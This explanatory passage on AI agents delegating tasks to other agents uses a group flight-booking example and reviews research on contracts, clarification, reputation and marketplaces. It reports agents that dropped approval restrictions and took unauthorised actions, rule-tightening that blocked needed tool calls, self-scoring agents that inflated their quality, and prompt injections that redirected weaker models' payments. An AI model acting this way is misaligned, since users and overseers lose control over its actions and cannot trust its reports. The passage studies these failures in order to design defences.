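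Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents brings little or nothing once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. They call this their most robust finding, but the statistical support is weaker than that suggests. Their strictest tests support the simpler result that tasks a single agent does well also tend to go well for teams. The evidence that the benefits of extra agents shrink is only suggestive after they correct for testing many factors at once. Their results also include exceptions to the 45% figure. Decentralised teams gained slightly on office tasks, where the single agent scored 63%, and centralised teams lost 19% on command-line tasks, where it scored 34%. The figure is a reasonable basis for trying one agent first, but not a strict cut-off for deciding whether to add more.

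Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, decentralised teams by 7.8, hybrid teams by 5.1 and centralised teams by 4.4. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the number of wrong results. Teams failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of a single agent. The ordering still makes sense, because a coordinator can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer. Centralised teams left out needed information in 8.3% of cases, against 24.1% for independent teams. In hybrid teams, 12.4% of cases involved misread messages, conflicting assignments or similar coordination failures.

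Later work mostly supports using one agent by default. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave one agent and five kinds of team equal reasoning budgets to answer questions that required several linked facts. They found the single agent best or statistically tied with the best, except at budgets too small for useful reasoning. The single agent did not always have the highest raw score. On one question set, with a budget of 500 tokens (short pieces of text), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60% alone and 66% when it split the question into steps.

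Their explanation comes from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M the messages that agents write from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises. An agent that makes perfect use of C therefore does at least as well as a team working from M. Real models make imperfect use of long or cluttered material, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up in those conditions.

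The inequality also assumes that the single agent starts with all the information, which is often false between companies. If B has access to group fares that A can't see, B's message gives A new information. Kim and colleagues likewise tested teams with common tools under one experimenter's control, so their results are more relevant to whether A should split itself into several agents than to whether it should hire B.

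*Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* (2026) tested a newer model than either study did. GPT-6.1 Sol planned eight electricity systems, both as a single agent and as a team. In the base-year runs, the single agent and the team chose plans of identical cost for five systems, and the team's plans cost slightly more for the other three. This is a narrow test on a very different task, but it gives no reason to expect that a stronger model benefits more from working as a team.

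### Learning how much to delegate

*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (Sun, 2026) treats delegation as a matter of degree, rather than a choice between A keeping a task and handing it over. A number α between 0 and 1 measures how much authority the delegatee gets. At 0 the delegatee only recommends, and at 1 it acts without review. In between, the system blends the delegatee's action with a default one. Blending works well for an investment portfolio, where the system can move halfway towards a proposed allocation. It works less well for buying a ticket, because C can't buy part of a seat, though A could treat α as a spending limit.

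The system learns on two levels. The inner level chooses a delegatee and a value of α so as to minimise

λ × (safety loss) + (1 − λ) × (efficiency loss)

The safety loss is the expected share of unsafe decisions, and the efficiency loss measures slow, poor or unfinished work. A further constraint requires each situation to be safe with probability at least 1 − δ, for example 95%. The outer level learns the weight λ, which is supposed to rise in risky situations and so lower α.

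The first of Sun's three mathematical results is that a higher λ never makes the chosen policy less safe. But one of its assumptions is that a higher λ never increases the safety loss of the best policy, which is nearly the same as the conclusion. The second result is that the inner level converges quickly on the best policy. This requires a loss function shaped like a smooth bowl with a single lowest point, and Sun acknowledges that deep neural networks may not meet that condition.

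The third result divides accountability along a chain. If A gives B a degree of 0.8 and B gives C a degree of 0.5, the formula assigns 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to each of B and C. Sun claims that such shares always add up to 1, but they add up to the first degree in the chain, which here is 0.8. The missing 0.2 would naturally belong to A, which kept that much authority, but the formula leaves A out.

The way the system learns λ is a more serious problem. The outer level minimises the same weighted sum as the inner one, and the easiest way to shrink that sum is to reduce the weight on the larger loss. So if the safety loss exceeds the efficiency loss, training tends to lower the weight on safety, the opposite of what Sun intends. The 95% constraint would still apply, but only if someone has already correctly specified which decisions count as unsafe. The framework takes that list as given and does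 not cover what a delegatee does while carrying out a task that was safe to delegate.

The first version of the paper, from April 2026, plans experiments in medicine, finance and education but reports none. In that plan, the safety constraint is mostly a cap on α in situations that someone has marked as high-risk, such as a cap of 0.8 when a portfolio's volatility exceeds 25%. A's developers could write a similar rule by hand, such as one that lets B reserve refundable fares on its own but requires the manager's approval for non-refundable ones.

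## Writing down the task

Once A decides to hand over the flights, it has to tell B what it wants. Suppose the manager wrote, "Get everyone there in time for the meeting on the 17th", and the meeting starts at 11 a.m. A asks B for "12 return flights on 17 November, at most €750 each". B asks C for "the 12 cheapest return fares on 17 November". C finds seats at €410 that land at 3.40 p.m., buys them and reports success. B sees 12 tickets under the limit and also reports success. All 12 people miss the meeting, although nobody disobeyed an instruction.

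### How a request changes on its way down

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) estimates how much of the principal's intent survives a chain of hand-offs by multiplying the fraction kept at each one, as the previous section did with success rates. If each hand-off loses 3% of the intent, the chain loses about 14% over five hand-offs and 26% over ten. The 3% is an illustration, not a measurement, and experiments show that some hand-offs are riskier than others.

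*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 600 office tasks in which certain actions needed the user's approval. In one task, the agents had to check supplier payments and prepare a batch, but issue nothing until she agreed. They had the tools to both prepare and issue the payments, and there was no attacker. In more than 70% of the cases where the restriction weakened or disappeared before reaching the agent doing the work, this happened at the first hand-off, even with three levels of supervisors.

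Agents did not lose the restriction more often when there were extra levels of supervisors, but once it was lost, they more often did what it had forbidden. Unauthorised actions rose from 2.7% of tasks with one level of supervisors to 19.8% with three. A single agent that read the whole request took such actions in 0.4% of tasks. For the trip, this suggests that A's message to B deserves the most care.

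A stronger model does not necessarily write a better message. GPT-5.6 Sol weakened or dropped the restriction in 44.7% of tasks, compared with 1.2% for the much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano. All-Sol teams still rarely took unauthorised actions, but hierarchies in which Sol led and Nano carried out the work took them in 24.9% of tasks. A language model judged whether each restriction had been kept, and it missed about one in six of the losses that human raters found, so the exact rates are less certain than the pattern.

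Agents also add things when they reword a request. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) asked four models from 2025 for facts such as the publication years of books. Each model either searched the web itself or had to pass each question to a fresh copy of itself that could search. For older facts, accuracy averaged 77% under both arrangements. For facts too recent for the models to have learned in training, accuracy was 75% with direct search and 66% with delegation.

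One of the recent books was the 2026 novel *The Night We Met*. GPT-5 didn't know it, so it asked its copy for the release year of the Lord Huron song with the same title. The copy answered 2015, which is correct for the song. When GPT-5 delegated questions about recent books and specified the kind of work, it was right only 4–6% of the time.

B could push back on a bad request. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of an "authority gradient" from aviation to explain why it might not. When one person far outranks another, the senior one may overestimate what the junior one knows and explain too little, and the junior one may not speak up. Language models have a similar tendency to go along with instructions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that developers generally do not train models to question a user's authority.

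But more scepticism would not have saved the trip. C's request was clear and legal and seemed complete, and C had no way of knowing about the meeting. C needed to know what the flights were for.

### Splitting the job into parts that someone can check

Contract-first decomposition, which means splitting a job repeatedly until someone can verify each piece, also affects how the delegator words the request. Tomašev and colleagues want the delegator to draft several ways of dividing the job, get estimates of the cost, time and chance of success for each, and keep the rejected plans in case it has to change course later.

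A could start by splitting "sort out the flights" into choosing 12 itineraries and buying the tickets. A can check the itineraries against the meeting time and the budget before B buys anything, and the airline can confirm the tickets afterwards.

This works badly for matters of taste. The manager wants a reasonable journey, and A might translate that into "no departure before 6.30 a.m. and at most one change". B could then book a trip that meets both conditions but includes a seven-hour wait in Frankfurt. Splitting the task further only produces more conditions like these. Tomašev and colleagues say that highly subjective tasks typically need a person to specify what is wanted and give feedback along the way. A could show the manager two or three itineraries before B buys.

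The parts can also pass their separate checks but not fit together. All 12 tickets might cost under €750 and be for flights that land by 10 a.m., but the flights might land at two airports 90 kilometres apart when A has booked only one coach. Neither B nor C knows about the coach, so A has to check the whole trip.

A check can also be easy to run but too shallow to show whether the user got what they asked for. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents that produced a chess program. The program passed superficial checks, such as whether the code ran, but didn't follow the rules of chess.

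### A contract for agent B

A task contract puts the goal and its limits into a form that both agents' software can read. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, adds such a contract to the LLM Delegate Protocol (LDP), an experimental protocol for handing tasks to language models. Prakash's example orders a summary of a quarterly report in at most 300 words, for at most five cents. A contract for the flights could extend the same layout:

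```json
{
  "contract_id": "trip-41-flights",
  "original_request": "Get everyone there in time for the meeting on the 17th",
  "objective": "Book return flights so that all 12 staff can attend the whole meeting (11:00-16:00, 17 November)",
  "success_criteria": [
    "One confirmed return ticket for each of the 12 named passengers",
    "Everyone lands at the city's main airport by 09:30 local time",
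    "No return flight leaves before 18:00 local time"
  ],
  "policy": {
    "budget": { "max_per_person_eur": 750, "includes": ["taxes", "cabin bag"] },
    "safety_constraints": ["Buy nothing until all 12 seats are on hold"],
    "data_limits": ["Send passport details only to the airline, at ticketing"],
    "max_delegation_depth": 1,
    "failure_policy": "fail_closed"
  },
  "verification_policy": ["Airline booking reference for every passenger"],
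  "deadline": "2026-11-02T17:00:00Z"
}
```

The objective includes the reason for the trip so that B can recognise flights that meet every listed condition but defeat the purpose, perhaps because the airline has announced a strike for that morning. The success criteria turn the objective into statements that A can check against the tickets.

The manager didn't specify whether "€9,000, or €750 each" means a strict limit per person or an average, so A has to decide when filling in the budget field. The difference matters if one employee lives far away and needs a €900 ticket. A has chosen the strict limit. A also states in the contract what the price includes, so that B doesn't quote a fare without luggage. The deadline is the time by which A needs the tickets.

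The data limits specify what B may pass on and when. In this contract, a delegation depth of 1 means that B may hire C but C may not hire anyone else. The evidence field requires an airline booking reference for every passenger. Its name comes from the "verification policy" that Tomašev and colleagues propose for A2A.

The failure policy comes from LDP. Under "fail closed", A rejects a result that breaches the contract and receives an error with B's work attached. Under "fail open", A accepts the result and logs the breach. Rejecting 11 tickets does not get the money back, so this contract also forbids B to buy anything until it has all 12 seats on hold.

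Tomašev and colleagues would add terms that protect B, such as compensation if the manager cancels and a right to renegotiate when outside events interfere. They also want the parties to agree beforehand on how often B reports progress.

LDP does much less to enforce a contract than the list of fields might suggest. Prakash calls it "policy expression, not platform enforcement" and is frank about the gaps:

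- Success criteria are free text, so a person or another model has to judge whether the result meets them.
- The delegator checks the budget and deadline only when the result arrives. In Prakash's example, the delegatee has already used 8,200 tokens against a limit of 6,000 when the delegator's software notices. A delegatee can also misreport what it used.
- The contract records the permitted depth of delegation, but nothing stops a delegatee from exceeding it.
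- A delegatee whose software does not recognise contracts ignores the contract and does the task anyway.

An overrun discovered afterwards costs only a few cents when the task is summarizing a report, but when the task is booking flights, B could already have spent thousands of euros. A therefore needs some control over the payment itself and cannot rely on having written "750" in a field.

A contract adds little overhead. Prakash's adds 525 bytes to a message, and checking the budget and deadline takes less than a millionth of a second. Prakash's experiments measured this overhead and, separately, tested ways to choose among agents that exaggerate their quality. They did not test whether agents do better work with a contract.

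### How often specifications are to blame

The best-known evidence comes from Cemri and colleagues, who ran seven popular frameworks for building teams of agents and collected traces, the full records of what the agents wrote and did. Six expert annotators started without a fixed list of failures, grouped the problems they saw, and refined the definitions until they labelled traces consistently. Their agreement reached 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. They identified 14 failure modes, which a language model then applied to a larger collection. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) puts the total at more than 1,600 traces.

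In the latest version of their paper, the failure modes that Cemri and colleagues class as system design account for about 44% of the failures. An earlier version called this category "specification issues" and put it at 41.77%, a figure that later papers such as *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quote.

The study supports the claim that poor specification is one of several common causes of failure, but neither number is the share of failures that better instructions would prevent. The largest item in the 44% is agents repeating steps they have already completed, at 15.7%. Another 12.4% is agents not recognising when to stop, which a clear success criterion might help with. Disobeying the task specification accounts for 11.8%, but in those cases the agent didn't follow a requirement it had been given. Failing to ask for clarification, at 6.8%, belongs to a different category.

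The shares also depend on the frameworks, tasks and older models in the collection. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* points out that a developer can't use the list to predict which of the 14 failures a particular design will show. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a later taxonomy, examines only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it can miss problems in discussions that reached the right one.

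Experiments that remove information from a request give better evidence about specifications, because the researchers know what is missing. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) planted three to five gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks. Some requirements were missing, some were ambiguous, and some contradicted each other. Agents could ask a simulated person questions, but the person answered only those aimed at a real gap.

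Trinh and colleagues tested four models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. With complete instructions, the models solved 86–91% of the database tasks and 67–85% of the programming tasks in at least one of three attempts. When the models had to find the gaps and ask, those ranges fell to 5–39% for database tasks and 1–9% for programming tasks. They designed the tasks to be nearly impossible without the missing answers, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of how models would do in ordinary work. But the results do show that models able to do a job often fail to notice when their instructions leave out something they need.

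### Fields or sentences

Structured fields let A's software refuse to send a contract that has no deadline, and let B's software copy the number 750 into its own contract with C without rewording it. A budget stated in a sentence may be dropped or changed when another agent summarizes it. The restrictions that agents lost in the *MasDrift* experiments were explicit sentences.

But structured limits can also fail if agents make them too strict. Xu and colleagues had a separate agent turn each user's request into a set of rules that made each tool available immediately, only after approval, or never. In one arrangement, each agent passed the rules to the next and could tighten but not loosen them. This eliminated unauthorised actions, but the agents could not foresee what later steps would require and tightened the rules too much. In the worst case, the rules blocked 54.5% of the necessary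 tool calls that agents attempted.

In the other arrangement, a checker outside the chain compared each pending action with rules taken directly from the user's request. It reduced unauthorised actions with every set of models and blocked at most 3.5% of the necessary calls. Both arrangements used the same format, so the difference came from whether agents in the chain could rewrite the rules.

That is why B's contract has an "original request" field, which B should pass on word for word. Doing so may reveal things in the manager's message that an outside company should not see. A can quote only the relevant sentence, but then A is again deciding what is relevant.

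Strict formats can also cause failures. *MASLab* (2025) found that in one system for assembling teams of agents, more than half of the failures on a set of maths problems occurred because a model didn't produce the required format. The model was small and is now old, so the problem is probably less severe today, but B's owner still has to decide what happens when a contract has a malformed field.

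A good request may not need special notation when both agents belong to the same owner. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, advises users to give each sub-agent an exact question, its permitted sources and tools, a return format, success criteria, and a point at which to stop and report uncertainty. These instructions cover most of what a task contract would, but in ordinary prose. *AM-Bench* (2026) also recommends stating limits before delegating, and specifying whether the user wants a diagnosis, a proposed change or an applied change. It bases this advice on experiments in which unclear limits weakened compliance, but does not test the advice itself.

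When companies delegate tasks to each other, it makes sense to put prices, times, permissions and evidence in separate fields, where details such as a spending limit are less likely to be misread. The purpose should be explained in a sentence, so that the recipient can respond sensibly to events the fields don't cover, such as an airline strike.

### When B should ask before acting

However careful A is, the contract will have gaps, and many will show up only once work begins. Trinh and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in database tasks when it could look at the databases, but 11% when it could only read the tasks. Similarly, B might not learn until the search that the only morning flight has nine seats left. Asking A to list every question at the start would not catch this.

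Waiting too long is expensive, though. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed information from tasks and supplied it at set points during the work, so that the result did not depend on whether a model thought to ask. The scores below come from tasks in which agents used software tools, and show the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded:

| Missing information | Never supplied | After 10% of the work | After 50% | After 90% | Supplied from the start |
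|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Which data to use | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

Correcting the goal late barely helped, because the agent had already built the wrong thing. Gulati and colleagues conclude that any clarification after the halfway point does more harm than good, but their results are less uniform. On programming tasks, agents scored 0.68 when told about a missing constraint after 90% of the work, compared with 0.56 when never told. The groups of tasks were also small, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single cut-off.

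None of the three models they observed working freely asked questions at good moments. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Telling a model to ask more doesn't solve this. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models prompted to ask either did so about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Training worked better in their tests, and Trinh and colleagues also improved a mid-sized model by rewarding well-aimed questions.

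*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) has an agent ask only when it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the goal and improve what it does next. In money terms, B should ask when

(chance that its guess is wrong) × (cost of a wrong guess) > (cost of asking)

Suppose B assumes that nobody needs a checked bag, there is a 20% chance that this is wrong, and adding bags later costs €60 more for each of the 12 staff. The assumption then costs €144 on average (0.2 × 12 × €60), which easily justifies a short question. B probably doesn't need to ask whether the staff prefer window seats.

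An agent need not stop working when it asks a question. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that compete for one person's attention and can keep working while they wait for an answer. B can keep comparing fares while A finds out about luggage, but B should not buy a non-refundable ticket until it has the answer.

Any such rule depends on B noticing its own uncertainty, which the tested models did badly. A can avoid relying on B's judgement by writing some of the questions into the contract. For example, the contract could require B to ask before buying if the flights arrive at different airports, if the fare excludes a cabin bag, or if fewer than 12 seats are available on the same morning. The contract should also specify who may answer. If C asks B when the meeting starts and B doesn't know, B could invent a plausible time, and C would treat the guess as confirmed.

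## Finding and choosing an agent

Any competent booking agent could carry out the contract for the flights, so A needs a reason to choose B over its competitors. A has to find out which agents offer the service, get offers from them and decide which claims to believe.

### Finding candidates

A can fetch the agent card of any travel company it already knows. To find others, it needs a registry, a searchable list of agents. Tomašev and colleagues describe registries that would record each agent's skills, past activity, completion rate and current availability. They doubt that central registries would scale, and prefer decentralised market hubs where delegators advertise tasks and agents bid for them.

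A also depends on what the candidates publish, and an A2A card has no field for price or quality. *LDP* (Prakash, 2026) introduced the LLM Delegate Protocol and proposed a card with more than 20 fields, including the underlying model and its version, typical cost and speed, a quality score between 0 and 1, and the agent's policy for handling data.

The richer card did not lead to better choices in Prakash's own test. A program chose among three small models using the full card, the skill names alone or a random draw, with 30 tasks for each method. A language model scored the work out of 10. The averages were 6.80 for the full card, 7.43 for skill names and 6.95 for random choice, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. A random draw from three agents finds the best one a third of the time, so the test is weak evidence about a market with thousands of agents.

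A market with thousands of agents may also be smaller than it looks. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ERC-8004, an open standard for registering and rating agents on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. Users registered 173,473 agents on three blockchains between the standard's launch in January 2026 and mid-May. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description that listed at least one service. More than half of those on Ethereum had no description. A should therefore check that a candidate responds before treating it as a competitor to B.

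### Calling for bids

A call for bids reaches all the candidates at once, so A doesn't have to question each one separately. The original form is Reid Smith's Contract Net Protocol of 1980. Its call for bids contains a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must contain and a closing time. The winning bidder can call for bids on parts of the task in the same way, so B could use the protocol to find C.

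Smith designed the protocol for computers cooperating on a shared problem, so a bidder had no reason to exaggerate. A's bidders may exaggerate because they belong to companies that want the sale.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a descendant for today's agents, a "request for quote" that would extend existing protocols. A would broadcast the request, and each interested agent would return a signed bid. With their six fields, B's could look like this:

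```json
{
  "agent_id": "(B's identifier)",
  "estimated_cost": "60.00 EUR",
  "estimated_duration": "1800s",
  "privacy_guarantee": "(how B protects the data)",
  "reputation_bond": "5.00 EUR",
  "expiry": "2026-11-02T12:00:00Z"
}
```

The signature lets A prove later what B offered. The bond is a small deposit that makes it expensive to flood the market with junk bids. The bid needs an expiry time because B can't hold a price open while fares change.

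A needs to know the chance of success, the evidence of past work and any subcontractors, but the bid has no fields for these, so A would not learn about C. The cost is only an estimate, and B can charge more unless the contract fixes the price. Tomašev and colleagues expect language-model agents to settle some of this by talking before they commit, which brings back the ambiguity of ordinary sentences.

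A broadcast also gives information away. If A sends the manager's whole request to 50 companies, all of them learn that 12 named employees will be in another city on 17 November. The call needs to include only the airports, dates and number of passengers. A can then send the names to the winner.

### Three bids for the flights

Suppose B and two rivals, D and E, answer the call. A first removes any bid that breaks a fixed limit, such as one from an agent that refuses to keep passport details out of its own records, however low its price. All three bids pass.

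A then compares expected costs, using the same reasoning as for the decision to delegate. It assumes that a failed booking would cost €3,000 in last-minute fares:

| | B | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fares plus fee | €8,700 | €8,440 | €8,580 |
| Failure rate the bidder claims | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Evidence | Airline receipts for 130 group bookings | None | Excellent ratings, all for single tickets |
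| Failure rate A assumes | 3% | 15% | 8% |
| Expected cost on the bidder's figure | €8,790 | €8,470 | €8,640 |
| Expected cost on A's figure | €8,790 | €8,890 | €8,820 |

If A believes every claim, D is the best choice by a wide margin and B is the worst. If A discounts claims that lack good evidence, B is narrowly the best. D would be a better choice than B if A estimated D's failure rate at below about 11.7%, and E would be if A estimated E's rate at below 7%. The prices are easy to compare, so the decision depends almost entirely on how much A discounts unproven claims.

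A awards the job by sending B the full contract, including the price from B's bid. A should wait for B to accept before turning down D and E.

### What "trust" covers

Tomašev and colleagues define trust as the delegator's degree of belief that an agent can carry out a task in line with its explicit limits and implicit intent. A has to break that belief into separate questions because the evidence for each is different.

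A needs to know who B is, which it can establish from a signature made with a known key. Otherwise, A can't connect B to its receipts or hold anyone to the contract. The next section covers permissions, including whether B's owner authorised it to make a particular deal.

Another question is whether the agent is competent. Test results and records of similar jobs help answer it, and B's 130 group bookings are better evidence than E's single tickets.

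The hardest question to answer is whether the agent will act in A's interest. B could be excellent at booking groups and still favour an airline that pays its owner a commission, and more tests of skill won't reveal this. A can ask who pays B and whether B's fee rises with the fare, and it can write a contract that penalises favouritism.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated an online market in which GPT-4o played all the buyers and sellers. Sellers chose whether to make high-quality or low-quality goods and how to advertise them, and buyers discovered the true quality only after paying. When only ratings held sellers accountable, they misdescribed their goods. Deception fell when sellers could back a claim with a deposit that they would lose if a buyer proved the claim false. GPT-4o ran the sellers in both cases, so the difference came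 from their incentives rather than their ability.

### When agents score themselves

D could claim a failure rate of 1% without any evidence. The LLM Delegate Protocol labels every quality score with its origin to help delegators treat such claims with suitable caution. The agent may have reported the score itself, the protocol's software may have measured it in earlier jobs, a named third party may have attested to it, or an outside service may have tested the agent on standard tasks.

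Prakash simulated what happens when a delegator ignores the difference. There were ten delegatees with true quality between 0.45 and 0.95. Seven reported their quality to within 0.02. The other three added 0.35 to 0.45, which put their claims above everyone else's. The quality of each piece of work was the delegatee's true quality plus a little random variation. Prakash ran 100 tasks under each of three rules:

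| How the delegator chose | Mean quality | Chose the best agent | Chose an inflating agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest self-reported score | 0.55 | 0% | 100% |
| At random | 0.68 | 6% | 25% |
| Highest attested score | 0.95 | 100% | 0% |

Prakash calls the first result a "provenance paradox", because using the quality scores led to worse work than ignoring them. This happens because a delegator that always takes the highest claim will always choose a liar if the liars claim the most. It also keeps choosing the same liar, so the figure of 0.55 largely reflects how bad that one agent was.

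Self-reported scores did worse than random choice in only 10 of the 36 settings Prakash tested, which varied the share of dishonest agents, the size of their exaggerations and the number of agents. In most of those 10, at least 30% of the agents were dishonest and their exaggerations were medium or large. In many other settings the scores were inflated but still useful.

The 0.95 for attested scores is also a best case, because "attested" in the simulation meant that the delegator knew each agent's true quality. A real attestation is a signed statement from somebody who may have tested the agent badly, long ago or on different work. The protocol allows for such statements, but Prakash acknowledges that no infrastructure for issuing them exists yet.

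A small test with real models gave weaker results. The candidates were Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku and a version of Haiku told to answer in one or two sentences. The restricted version had the highest self-reported quality, 0.95. Claude Sonnet scored the answers to ten reasoning tasks out of 10. Choosing by self-report averaged 8.90, while choosing by attested scores averaged 9.30, no better than choosing at random. Sonnet was also marking its own answers, and a gap of 0.4 over ten tasks could easily be noise.

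The experiment is a good reason not to rank bids by unverified scores when several bidders may be exaggerating, but it does not show how much A should pay for verified scores.

### How reputations go wrong

An agent's reputation is a public record of its past work. Each delegator can set its own minimum standard for reputation, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest basing an agent's freedom on this record. An agent with a short history might face a low spending cap and mandatory checks, while one with a long, good history works with little supervision.

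This gives agents a reason to behave well, but also to manipulate the record. An agent can inflate its score by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks. E's excellent ratings may be honest and still be weak evidence that it can get 12 people onto the same flight. Tomašev and colleagues propose replacing the single score with signed credentials for particular skills, so that A could look for an agent with a credential in group bookings.

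Reviewers can lie as well. A delegator might report that good work failed in order to drive a competitor out of the market, or praise an agent it has never used. ERC-8004 lets reviewers attach proof of payment or a link to the task, but more than 98% of the feedback records on the three blockchains include neither, according to *AgentValve* (2026), which cites Xiong and colleagues.

False reviews become much more powerful when one person can post them under many names. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. ERC-8004 forbids an agent's owner from rating it, but the owner can open another account in seconds. The median cost of posting a rating ranged from about a quarter of a US cent on Base to 5.5 cents on Ethereum. Xiong and colleagues looked for reviewers that behaved as coordinated groups:

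| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings posted | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback once flagged reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The flags come from patterns of behaviour, so some of these reviewers may be innocent. But even a few fake reviewers could do serious damage, because the simplest way to read the registry is to average the ratings, and the standard puts almost no limit on their size. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single new rating of

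(n + 1)t − nm

moves the average to any target t. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring it down to zero. Honest reviewers cause trouble too, because the same field can hold a score out of 5, a score out of 100 or an agent's revenue in dollars.

ERC-8004 warns that a plain average of ratings is vulnerable to Sybil attacks, and it makes the reader choose whose ratings to count. To choose well, A would need to know which reviewers are reliable. The specification envisages ratings of the reviewers themselves, but Xiong and colleagues found that these do not exist yet.

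*AgentValve* proposes a different defence, in which each agent extends a limited amount of trust to others. A fraudster can create a thousand agents that vouch for one another, but this doesn't increase the trust that honest agents extend to the group. An honest newcomer would also have to earn some of that limited trust.

Newcomers are a problem for every reputation system. In *Agent Bazaar*, a simulated market for used cars, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) gave each new seller a reputation of 0.8 out of 1. One dishonest owner ran several sellers and replaced any whose reputation fell below 0.3 with a new one at 0.8. Starting everyone at zero would make replacing sellers pointless, but it would also leave honest newcomers without customers. A can reduce this problem by giving an unknown agent a job that A can check and repeat, such as a fare search, before trusting it with a purchase.

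Early winners may also be hard to displace. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) compared AI agents in simulated markets for expert services with people in earlier experiments. A larger share of the agents took part, but their trade was much more concentrated among a few sellers. If real markets develop this way, a few sellers will also collect most of the reviews.

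Finally, a record can suddenly go out of date. B's owner could replace the underlying model with a cheaper one, and the 130 receipts would then describe the old model's work. Including the model's version on the agent's card would help if the owner updates it truthfully. The owner can also change, because an agent's identity under ERC-8004 is a token that people can sell, and the agent's ratings stay attached to the token.

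### How AI agents choose in simulated markets

Even with honest bids and good records, A might choose badly. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft tested this in a simulated market where each customer and each business had its own agent. In the larger version, 100 customers looked for particular dishes or building services among 300 invented businesses. The customers' agents could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay. A purchase satisfied a customer only if it included everything she had asked for, and the researchers measured the value she got minus the price.

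When a perfect search tool supplied the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With a more realistic search, increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses they found.

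They also favoured whoever answered first, choosing the first offer 60–100% of the time and rarely the third. The preference was weakest for GPT-4.1 in one of the two markets, where it chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Bansal and colleagues suspect that this helps explain the harm from longer lists, because an agent that contacts many unsuitable businesses is more likely to receive a poor offer first. In such a market, B's owner would gain more from replying quickly than from finding better fares.

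A's developers can largely remove this bias without a better model. Ordinary software can hold all bids until the closing time, discard those that break a fixed limit and calculate the expected costs. If a language model still has to weigh the remaining bids, the software can present them together in random order.

Bansal and colleagues also let businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. Some claimed fake awards or invented happy customers, some spread rumours of food poisoning at rival restaurants, and some included prompt injections that instructed customers' agents to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these, but GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable, and prompt injection often redirected all their payments to the manipulator. These models are now old, so the results are better evidence that resistance varies between models than of how well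 current models would resist.

Prices can influence an agent without any deception. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), sellers of a camera opened at either $520 or $550, and the higher opening generally led to a higher final price. The final price was lowest when the buyer made the first offer. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found a similar effect in trading between several agents, where the first offer pulled the other side's opening offers towards it. Neither experiment tested a published budget, but they give A a reason to keep the €750 limit out of its call for bids. A can still reject offers above the limit and include the limit in the contract.

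Karten and colleagues tested newer models (Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4) as buyers in their used-car market. Twelve sellers faced twelve buyers over 50 rounds, and one dishonest owner controlled up to nine of the sellers. When the owner controlled three sellers, those sellers took less than 5% of all revenue. When the owner controlled nine, they took only 10–17%, even though they made up three-quarters of the sellers. Buyers avoided much of the fraud partly by buying less, and bids per round fell from about ten to six.

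Honest sellers had nearly perfect reputations and fraudulent sellers' reputations fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, but the buyers did not use this gap consistently. When half the sellers were fraudulent, telling Gemini buyers to compare each car's price, description and seller reputation reduced the fraudsters' share of revenue by about 30%, without much loss of trade. Karten and colleagues ran each setting only three times, so the exact figures are uncertain. A's developers could easily give A similar instructions for comparing bids.

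## Granting authority and limiting it down the chain

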